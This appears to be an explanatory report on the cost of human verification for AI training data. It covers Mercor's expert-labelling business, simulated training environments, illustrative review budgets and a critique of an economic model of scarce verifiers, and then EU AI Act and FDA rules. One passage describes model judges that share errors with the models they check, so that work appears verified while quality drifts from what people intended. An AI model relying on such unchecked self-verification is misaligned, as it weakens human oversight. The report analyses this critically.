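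Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, according to 茄子. If contractors remain its main direct cost, their share of revenue would fall from about two thirds to 44% by 2030, though their total pay could still rise if revenue grew fast enough. Mercor also expects foundation-model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more evaluation and training to other companies.

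For now, a few buyers account for most of the revenue. *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear* (Hornstein), which reports on the 91% figure, calls this concentration a risk to Mercor's business. Meta had already suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March 2026. Revenue could fall quickly if one or two large developers found a cheaper way to train, so even very fast growth is weak evidence that the cost is permanent.

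### Simulated workplaces

One cheaper way might be a *reinforcement learning environment*, a simulated setting in which a model practises a task and gets a score. For example, in a simulated accounting program, code can check whether the model entered an invoice correctly. 茄子 reports that some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in some cases. Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs such environments, in July 2026 and plans to spend part of its November funding on simulated settings for professional tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor's $750 Million Series D Doubles Valuation to $20 Billion* (2026).

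Building these settings, which Mercor's workers call "world-building", takes a lot of expert work. A team of lawyers, consultants or bankers plays the staff of an invented company and produces 100 or more documents. In one case, the company was a mining firm considering a move into data centres. A second team then looks for tasks that the model fails, and writes rubrics and ideal answers for them. One worker remembered spending 16 hours a day on the documents for several days in a row.

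The experts' work can then be reused. Suppose a simulated company takes 400 hours to build at $100 an hour, and models make 100,000 attempts at tasks in it. The expert work costs 40 cents per attempt, far less than having a professional grade each one. But code can check only some of the results, such as whether the model used the right figures from the accounts. The grade for its advice about data centres depends on the rubric, and so on what the second team thought to include. Mercor still considers human experts irreplaceable in complex, high-risk fields such as law.

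### When paid experts use AI

Data companies sell human work and forbid their contractors to use AI for it. Workers' accounts suggest that the companies' own demands make this rule harder to follow. One retail specialist had to find tasks that a model would fail, and her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to change her prompt so that they would fail. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written. Staff at data companies told 科技迷M that keeping out AI-generated work is a constant struggle.

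One worker's account doesn't show how common this is. The harm also depends on the task. A prompt that a chatbot helped to write is still useful if the model fails on it, which the developer can check. A grade copied from a chatbot is much worse, because the developer bought it as evidence independent of any model.

Copied grades also make a model judge look better than it is. The judge that passed 91% of a sample of summaries, when clinicians passed 82%, had a measured bias of 9 points. If a fifth of the clinicians had secretly copied the judge's verdicts, their recorded pass rate would have been 83.8% and the measured bias 7.2 points. More labels from the same clinicians would not correct this. The cost of a reliable human label therefore includes making sure that a person produced it, through monitoring, duplicate grading or supervised work.

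### A worked budget

The following budget is an illustration, with invented prices. A synthetic discharge summary costs $0.05 to generate, a specialist's review costs $40, and half the summaries pass. If a specialist reviews every summary, the developer pays for two reviews to get one accepted summary:

$$\frac{0.05+40}{0.5}=\$80.10.$$

All but ten cents of that is review, so even free generation would hardly change the total. A better generator would help more, because the developer would pay for fewer reviews of summaries that fail. With a 90% pass rate, an accepted summary would cost $44.50. But as long as a person reads each summary, the cost can't fall below the price of one review.

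The $40 is probably too low for difficult work. If contractors receive two thirds of what the buyer pays, an expert who earns $45 an hour costs the buyer about $68, and $40 pays for 36 minutes. If the expert earns $200 an hour, it pays for 8 minutes. The comparisons in *GDPval* took professionals more than an hour.

The developer could instead have specialists audit a random 5% of the summaries. The average cost would fall to $2.05 per summary, 98% of it still for human work. But the specialists would find and remove only about 250 of the 5,000 bad summaries in a set of 10,000.

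But an audit can measure quality cheaply. With 500 reviews, the developer can estimate the share of bad summaries to within about 4 percentage points, whether the dataset has 10,000 summaries or a million. A model judge can then filter the summaries. The last two rows of the table assume that the judge costs one cent per summary and passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones.

| Method | Summaries generated | Human reviews | Total cost | Human share of cost | Bad summaries among those kept |
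|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists review everything | 10,000 | 10,000 | $400,500 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Specialists audit 5% | 10,000 | 500 | $20,500 | 98% | 49% |
| Judge filters, specialists audit 500 that pass | 10,000 | 500 | $20,600 | 97% | 17% |
| Judge filters, specialists audit 500 that pass | 1,000,000 | 500 | $80,000 | 25% | 18% |

The first row assumes that specialists make no mistakes. The human work needed to remove bad summaries grows with the number of summaries, but the work needed for an audit that measures how many are bad does not have to. So human work can become a small share of the budget at large scale, even though the developer still needs the audit.

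Whether an 18% rate of bad summaries is acceptable depends on how the developer uses them. Training may still work despite scattered mistakes, but if the judge consistently passes summaries that omit a stopped drug, the developer has to pay for more reviews or a better rubric.

### The argument for a recurring cost

The case that developers will always have to pay for human verification in these fields rests on three premises:

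- No program can settle whether an answer is good.
- Generating more data adds no outside information about quality.
- The outside information that a developer already has goes out of date as models, tasks and professional standards change.

If these are true, developers need new outside information from time to time. They need to buy it from people only if people are the sole source, or at least the cheapest. Each step holds only in some circumstances.

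**New automatic checkers.** Programs will take over some of the checking. A hospital could have one that compares the medication list in a summary with the pharmacy's records. The savings would be limited, because such a program would look for only certain kinds of error and specialists would still have to review every summary that passed. Suppose it caught 60% of the bad summaries in the illustrative budget, at no cost and without rejecting any good ones. Specialists would still have to read 7,000 of the 10,000 summaries, and the cost of an accepted summary would fall from $80.10 to $56.10.

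A program could replace specialists entirely if good summaries, and only good ones, almost always passed its check. Someone would first have to show this by comparing the program's results with clinicians' judgments or patient outcomes, which could be a large one-time expense.

**Stronger teacher models.** A stronger model can be the outside source for the developer of a weaker one. A small company that wants a model to write discharge summaries might train it on the output of one leading model and use another as the judge, without ever hiring a clinician. The developer of the leading model may have hired many clinicians, but it can spread that expense over all its customers. Most companies could therefore avoid paying for human verification directly, while the developers of leading models continue to pay for it.

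The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. Even the best teacher model can't supply information it never learned, such as a particular hospital's rule about which test results the family doctor needs to see.

**Real-world outcomes.** Outcomes can provide new information without anyone judging the model's work. If an advertisement increases sales, no expert has to judge the writing. Where results are this quick and plentiful, developers may not need to buy human verification, even if they permanently need an anchor.

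Outcomes are harder to use for discharge summaries. Suppose better summaries would cut readmissions within a month from 15% of patients to 14%. A hospital would need about 39,000 patients, half with each kind of summary, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The hospital records readmissions anyway, so the data might cost little, but the result would take months, and some patients would get the worse summaries in the meantime. Readmission rates also wouldn't reveal faults that cause other kinds of harm. A few hundred clinician reviews would often be quicker and more informative.

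A model judge could become more accurate than the clinicians whose verdicts developers now buy. More of those verdicts would then help little, and training the judge on them could make it worse.

It is hard to tell when the judge has reached this point. Suppose clinicians are right about 90% of summaries. A judge that was right about 95%, and whose mistakes were independent of the clinicians', would agree with them on only 86%, while a judge that copied all their mistakes would agree with them every time. Ranking the judges by agreement with clinicians would therefore put the worse one first. To see which was better, the developer would need patient outcomes, or a panel of specialists with more time and information than an ordinary reviewer.

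When the standard is readers' taste, a judge can predict what readers will like better than any single editor can, but it needs new information about them when their taste changes.

A developer can keep using a set of expert judgements until it goes out of date. A rubric about warfarin and ibuprofen should last for years, but a measurement of how lenient a judge is may no longer be accurate for the next model.

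The annual cost depends heavily on how quickly audit results go out of date. If a developer audits 50 kinds of professional task with 500 reviews each, at $40 a review, one round costs $1 million. That comes to $500,000 a year if the results hold for two years. If every new model needs a new audit and the developer releases four models a year, the annual cost is $4 million. Both amounts are small for a leading developer.

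They also allow a rough comparison with the market. If all of Mercor's 100 or so customers ran four such rounds a year, the total would be $400 million, about 13% of the $3 billion a year that Foody claims, and most of the spending would be for something other than keeping an anchor. But if a review cost $300, roughly the price of an hour at Mercor's highest rate, the same audits would cost the full $3 billion. The amount developers spend is therefore consistent with either a small or a large anchoring cost.

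The argument is most convincing for a developer whose model leads its field, in work where outcomes arrive late and standards keep changing. It is much weaker for a company that follows a year behind with a cheaper model.

### A model of scarce verifiers

The prices in the budget stayed fixed. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that human verification will become relatively scarcer as automation spreads. They give every task $i$ a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

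$$c_A(i)=\frac{H_i}{K_C\,(A+K_{IP})},\qquad c_H(i)=\frac{w\,t_i}{S}.$$

In the first formula, $H_i$ is the complexity of the task, $K_C$ is computing power, $A$ is public knowledge and $K_{IP}$ is private data. More computing power or knowledge makes automation cheaper. In the second, $w$ is an expert's wage, $t_i$ is the time before anyone learns whether the work was good, and $S$ is the expert's experience. The delay adds to the cost because the verifier is responsible for any mistake until it comes to light. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting.

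A company automates a task if $c_A$ is below the human wage. It verifies the result if $c_H$ is below $B$, the most it is willing to spend on verification. This gives four kinds of task:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial zone" | "Runaway risk zone" |
| **Expensive to automate** | "Human artisan zone" | "Pure tacit zone" |

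The danger comes from tasks that companies have a reason to automate even though they can't afford to check the results. As computing power grows, more tasks become cheap to automate, but people's experience in checking them can't grow as fast. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply and the share that people can affordably verify the *measurability gap*.

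The gap can also widen because people lose experience. In the simpler version of the model, experience changes according to

$$\dot S = T_m + T_{sim} - dS,$$

where $T_m$ is time spent on ordinary work, $T_{sim}$ is time spent on simulated practice and $d$ is the rate at which experience is lost, for example through retirement. Junior doctors learn to judge discharge summaries partly by writing them. If a model writes them all, $T_m$ falls, and fewer of those doctors become good verifiers. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

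An invented example shows how slowly this works. Let $d$ be 0.1 a year, $T_m$ 0.4 and $T_{sim}$ 0.1, so experience is steady at 5. Automation then cuts $T_m$ to 0.1, and experience falls gradually towards 2. With wages unchanged, a review that costs $40 today would cost $52 after five years, $64 after ten and $100 in the long run. A hospital willing to pay at most $60 would stop buying reviews within the decade. Junior doctors would have to spend four times as long on simulated practice to keep experience at 5.

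Experts who correct a model's work also make themselves easier to replace. When a lawyer corrects a model's contract, the correction becomes training data and lowers the cost of automating similar work. Mercor's business depends on experts accepting these jobs anyway, and each has reason to, because another expert will take the money if they refuse.

Companies can avoid paying people to verify work by having models check other models, and the cost of this falls towards zero as computing power grows. But Catalini and colleagues add a penalty for errors that the checker shares with the model it checks, and this penalty multiplies how fast systems drift from what people intended. More work then appears verified while its quality falls.

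Verification is a continuing expense in this model. Let $\tau$ be the degree to which systems do what people intend, from 0 to 1, and let $T_{nm}$ be the time people spend on steering and checking. With a constant positive gap $\Delta m$, $\tau$ settles at

$$\tau^\star=\frac{T_{nm}}{T_{nm}+\eta\,\Delta m},$$

where $\eta$ measures how sensitive the systems are to drift. If $T_{nm}$ is 0.3 and $\eta\,\Delta m$ is 0.1, then $\tau^\star$ is 0.75. If the gap doubles, it falls to 0.6, and people have to spend twice as much time to restore it. If they stop altogether, $\tau$ decays towards zero.

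### Objections to the model

These results follow from equations that Catalini and colleagues did not estimate from data. The decay of $\tau$ is an assumption. An AI model that nobody retrains doesn't drift by itself, although the work people give it may change. Because the assumed decay makes the cost recur, the equations aren't independent evidence that it does.

The scarcity is also partly a matter of definition. In the model, a check becomes ordinary automated work once a program can perform it, and it no longer counts as verification. Human verification is whatever remains, and the equations don't determine how much that is.

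The formula for the cost of verification is hard to reconcile with how graders are paid. If it applied to grading, a diagnosis that takes six months to confirm would cost six times as much to grade as one that takes a month. But Mercor pays its contractors by the hour, and nothing in the workers' accounts suggests that they are held responsible for a patient's health afterwards. The formula better fits a law partner, who remains responsible for a legal opinion after signing it, than an expert who labels data.

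How experience affects the cost of verification depends on wages. Catalini and colleagues consider the case where an expert's wage rises faster than experience does. More experienced verifiers then cost more per task, and by the same formula, a loss of experience would make verification cheaper. The prediction that automating junior work raises the cost requires wages to rise more slowly than experience. Part of the problem is that $S$ stands for both one expert's experience and the experience available in the whole economy. If experts became rare, their wages would probably rise even if each of them knew no more than before.

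In the equation for $\dot S$, time spent on verification adds nothing to experience, which seems too pessimistic. A junior doctor who checks a model's summaries against patients' records, and then sees which patients return, presumably learns something about good summaries. She may learn less than she would by writing them, but if she learns anything, the loss of experience is smaller than the equation implies.

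The measurability gap can also be misleading, as Catalini and colleagues acknowledge. If machines can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can affordably verify 60%, the gap is zero. But if only 30% of tasks are in both groups, companies can still automate another 30% without checking the results.

A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others, which the paper cites, provides some evidence for the missing junior loop. It found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where AI did the work instead of assisting with it. This shows that fewer young people are getting such jobs, but it doesn't yet show that there will be too few competent verifiers, since that shortage would take years to become visible.

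In the short run, automation may instead lower the price of verification, because professionals who lose their jobs can become verifiers. Several of the interviewed workers had lost writing work to AI before they joined Mercor. One was later offered a nearly identical project with harder tasks for $8 an hour less. The cost could therefore fall while experienced people are looking for work, then rise when they retire and too few others have learned to replace them.

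## What laws and policy proposals require

A law can require companies to pay for verification regardless of its market price, but few laws do so for training data. The main rules in the European Union and the United States mostly cover what companies disclose or how people supervise a finished product. One EU provision favours synthetic data over real data.

### The EU AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places many of its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as certain medical devices, or safety components of those products. Others are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. A tool for writing fiction or ordinary contracts normally falls outside both groups. Whether a model that drafts discharge summaries is high-risk depends largely on whether regulators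 treat it as a medical device.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Lawmakers said that delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

| Provision | Applies from | Effect on human verification |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, data quality | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products | An indirect cost |
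| Article 14, human oversight | The same dates | A cost of using the system, not of checking training data |
| Article 4a, sensitive data in bias checks | Already applies | Favours synthetic data where it is good enough |
| Article 53, summary of training content | August 2025 for new models | Disclosure only |
| Article 50(2), marking of AI output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Disclosure only |

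The high-risk duties have exceptions. Under the terms the European Union adopted, a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, the provider and the authority must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Commission can also limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to some products, including medical devices, where other EU law protects people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify which ones, so the data duties for medical AI are not yet settled.

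### Data quality without a required checker

The European Commission's *Article 10*, in the version with the Omnibus changes, requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must also manage how they collect and label data, and must look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Training a model on its own drafts could create such a loop.

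Article 10 doesn't require a person to do the labelling or checking, so a provider could use a model judge. But the provider would have to justify its claim that the data contain few errors, which is hard to do without asking people when there is no automatic checker. The cost of complying is therefore probably closer to that of an audit than to that of having a specialist review every example. The article sets no acceptable error rate, though the delayed technical standards may make the duty more concrete.

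Synthetic data are lawful under Article 10 if they meet the same requirements as real data. Representativeness could be the hardest requirement to meet, because the share of men in the X-rays that He and colleagues generated rose with each round of retraining. But providers may meet the requirements with a combination of datasets, so they can use synthetic examples to fill gaps in real data.

### When providers must consider synthetic data first

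A provider that wants to check whether its diagnostic model works less well for an ethnic minority needs to know patients' ethnicity, which EU law protects as a special category of personal data. Under Article 4a of the AI Act, which replaced a paragraph of Article 10, the provider may use this information only if it can't do the check effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also record why other data wouldn't be enough. In 2026 the EU extended this permission, under the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to companies with other kinds of AI.

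This preference protects privacy, but it can be hard to apply. Finding out whether synthetic patients would reveal the bias requires comparing them with real ones, which the provider isn't allowed to use until it has reason to think synthetic patients are inadequate. If published experiments show that a generator distorts the mix of patients, the provider has reason to doubt what its output shows about bias.

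The provider must delete the sensitive data once the bias has been corrected or the data reaches the end of its retention period, whichever comes first. The provider may therefore have to collect such data again to test each new model, instead of reusing the same data as an anchor.

### Oversight of a system in use

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking.

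The duty in Article 14 concerns what people can do once the system is running, so a provider can't satisfy it by having experts check its training data. A doctor who overrides a wrong recommendation protects one patient, but the model doesn't change unless someone adds the correction to a later training set. An error in the training data may also go unnoticed for years if it affects only rare cases.

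Article 14 also does not generally require a person to check every output. The exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. The final Article 14 still mainly lists what the system must enable overseers to do. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent, trained people to oversee them. A hospital would therefore pay for its overseers' time, while the system's provider would pay for the design that makes their work possible.

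### Disclosure of training data

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained the model on, whether or not anyone uses the model for high-risk work. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the purpose is transparency, particularly so that people can exercise their copyright and personal data rights. The summary is not meant to certify that the data were accurate.

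Providers must follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission describes as a "common minimal baseline". According to its *General FAQ*, they must give information about synthetic data as well as public, private, scraped and user data.

According to ISMS.online's guide for companies, *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, the template's synthetic category includes data made from another model's outputs, such as AI feedback for reinforcement learning. It excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data. Datasets that the provider paid people to label go under "other sources".

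These categories could hide some of the most important uses of models. If a model judge decides which human-written examples to keep, a provider might reasonably call that cleaning, even though a consistent bias in the judge would shape what the new model learned. It is also unclear whether a model that rewrites hospital notes has enriched them or created new ones, and rewriting can remove a large share of the facts.

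California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, requires similar disclosure from developers of generative AI offered to people in the state. They must say whether they used synthetic data generation and may explain why. The statute defines this as making artificial data that share some statistical characteristics with "seed data". That definition clearly covers invented patient records based on real ones, but less obviously covers a model judge's preferences between two answers. The EU template does cover AI feedback.

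Neither law requires anyone to check the data, so the main burden is paperwork. A statement that a developer used synthetic data would help researchers who study drift in deployed models only if it also gave the amount used for each model version.

### Clinicians' verdicts in medical device reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to making human verification a cost of regulatory compliance. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends that companies explain how they set the *reference standard*, the best available account of the truth against which they test a device. If clinicians set the standard, the company should describe how they graded the cases, how the company resolved disagreements and how much the clinicians' grades varied.

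FDA guidance doesn't bind companies, and a laboratory result or a patient's later diagnosis can sometimes serve as the reference standard instead of expert judgement. But when only expert judgement can settle a case, a company that ignores the guidance has to convince the FDA another way. The company pays for this work, which mostly concerns test data. It can still train the device on labels from a model.

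Synthetic cases could enlarge a test set, for example by adding cases of a rare disease. A company that relied on them would presumably have to show that the results carry over to real patients. That would require real cases and a reference standard, so synthetic data could reduce the number of clinicians' verdicts needed but not eliminate them. A tool that only drafts discharge summaries may not count as a medical device, in which case none of this applies.

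### Tagging AI-written text in health records

He and colleagues want stricter rules for health records. They cite figures showing that 31.5% of US hospitals had adopted generative AI and another 24.7% planned to do so soon. They propose persistent tags on AI-written text, a minimum share of verified human-written data in retraining, and a clinician's explicit approval of AI-written documents for patients.

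Tags would let developers pick out the human-written records, and those records slow drift. No experiment has tested tagging. It would probably be cheap. Software companies would have to add it to record systems, and hospitals would pay for it through their contracts.

The law firm Cobalt notes that the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since August 2026, and that the EU's AI Office has developed a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. Providers must mark their systems' output, but the mark could disappear when a doctor copies a paragraph into a patient's file. One proposal is to use a tag that stays with the text in the record.

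A simple tag also can't describe text written by both a person and a model. If a doctor changes one dose in a model's draft, the letter is still mostly AI-written, but the correction may be the most valuable part of it. Hospitals could store the original draft with the final version. Developers would then see exactly what the doctor changed, but they couldn't tell whether the doctor had checked the unchanged sentences.

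### A minimum share of human-written data

A fixed minimum share of real data has much weaker support. He et al. suggest that at least 50–75% of the data may need to be real, but they acknowledge that the right share probably varies and that their threshold may not hold in other clinical settings.

A regulator could hardly derive a legal limit on the share of real data from their measurements. To measure misplaced confidence, they divided a model's perplexity on real reports by its perplexity on its own output. The ratio was 5.1 with 75% real data, which they describe as close to clinically acceptable, but it was also 5.1 for a filtered mixture with only 25% real data. The two results aren't strictly comparable because they use different figures for perplexity on the models' own output. For images, filtering a mixture with 25% real data brought quality close to that of an unfiltered mixture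 with 50%.

Kovač and colleagues also found in their experiments that the safe share differed between kinds of text. No general empirical evidence supports a single minimum for X-ray reports, psychiatric notes and discharge summaries.

The cost would depend on how a hospital complied. Suppose it has 20,000 human-written notes and 80,000 AI-written ones. If at least 50% of its training notes had to be human-written, it could use all the human-written notes and 20,000 of the AI-written ones. To use the other 60,000, it would need 60,000 more human-written notes, which would cost $1.5 million at $25 of clinician time per note. Most hospitals would surely leave out the surplus AI-written notes instead, so the rule would limit synthetic data without leading to any new human work.

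A hospital could also meet the minimum entirely with out-of-date notes. He and colleagues call human data a "non-renewable reference standard", but clinicians can write new records if someone pays them. Requiring every new model to be tested on recent human-written records that include enough rare conditions would address the danger more directly than requiring a fixed share of human-written records in the training data.

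### When attestation becomes a formality

Explicit attestation, the remedy proposed by He and colleagues, would have a clinician formally confirm each AI-written document before it went to a patient. This would make someone responsible for the document, but it wouldn't give the clinician more time. Their own argument that hurried clinicians miss errors in fluent text therefore counts against the remedy.

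Suppose a hospital sends 20,000 discharge letters a year and a clinician's time costs $100 an hour. Checking each letter for three minutes would cost $100,000. If clinicians spent only 15 seconds on each letter before signing it, the cost would be about $8,000. The signatures would look the same in the record, and a hospital under financial pressure would have little reason to ask how long each check took.

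He and colleagues didn't measure how many errors clinicians miss, but a hospital could measure this by having a second clinician recheck a random sample of letters. At ten minutes each, 200 letters would take about 33 hours and cost about $3,300, and the result would show whether the first check was worth paying for.

Attestation could also damage the training data if a hospital treated signed drafts as verified human work. If half of its supposedly human notes were drafts that clinicians had signed without reading, a training set labeled 50% human would be only 25% human. The proposed minimum applies to text that people wrote, so the tag would have to stay on a draft after a clinician approved it.

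### Ground truth as a public good

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu propose that governments treat verified ground truth and the infrastructure for checking AI as public goods. Verified ground truth here means data that someone has confirmed is correct, such as expert-graded cases. One developer's use of either resource doesn't leave less for others, but each developer will pay only for the benefit it expects for itself.

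If 20 companies each bought the same 500 clinician reviews at $40, they would spend $400,000 on work that a public body could buy once for $20,000. Taxpayers would pay, or the companies could share the cost through a levy. There is some practical support for this idea, since several research teams have used the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench without hiring physicians to write them again. But OpenAI, a private company, produced HealthBench, so such data don't always require public money.

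Companies could share rubrics but not audits, since each audit covers only one model. Public test questions lose their value once developers train on the answers, so a public body would have to keep some cases secret, run the tests itself and pay experts to write new cases as medicine changed. Sharing would remove duplicate spending but not the need for new human work.

Leading developers might also object, since many treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Public data would help their smaller rivals most.

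### Liability for unchecked work

Catalini and colleagues also want liability rules that make companies pay for rare but severe harm. Without such rules, they argue, a company that deploys unchecked AI keeps the profits while others bear much of the risk.

Suppose each unreviewed discharge letter causes an average of $60 in harm, and a $40 review prevents three quarters of it. The review is worthwhile because it prevents $45 of harm. But if the company has to pay for only a third of any harm, the review saves it just $15, so the company won't buy it. The company will buy the review if it has to pay for all the harm.

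Liability doesn't favour human verification in particular. If a model judge could prevent $40 of the harm for one cent, the company would use it, and a $40 human review to reduce the remaining harm would no longer be worth the money. This is an advantage over compulsory attestation, which would still take up clinicians' time even if a cheaper check became better.

Liability is hard to apply because it is difficult to prove who caused the harm. A patient may return to hospital because of a bad letter, a missed appointment or the illness itself. A small company might also go bankrupt before it paid for a serious failure. Catalini and colleagues expect businesses to emerge that insure the results of AI work, which could help with bankruptcy, but insurers need records of past losses to set their prices, and few exist for rare failures of new systems. The argument for liability also rests mainly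 on an economic model whose equations nobody has estimated from data, so it gives a reason to price the risk but doesn't show how large the risk is.
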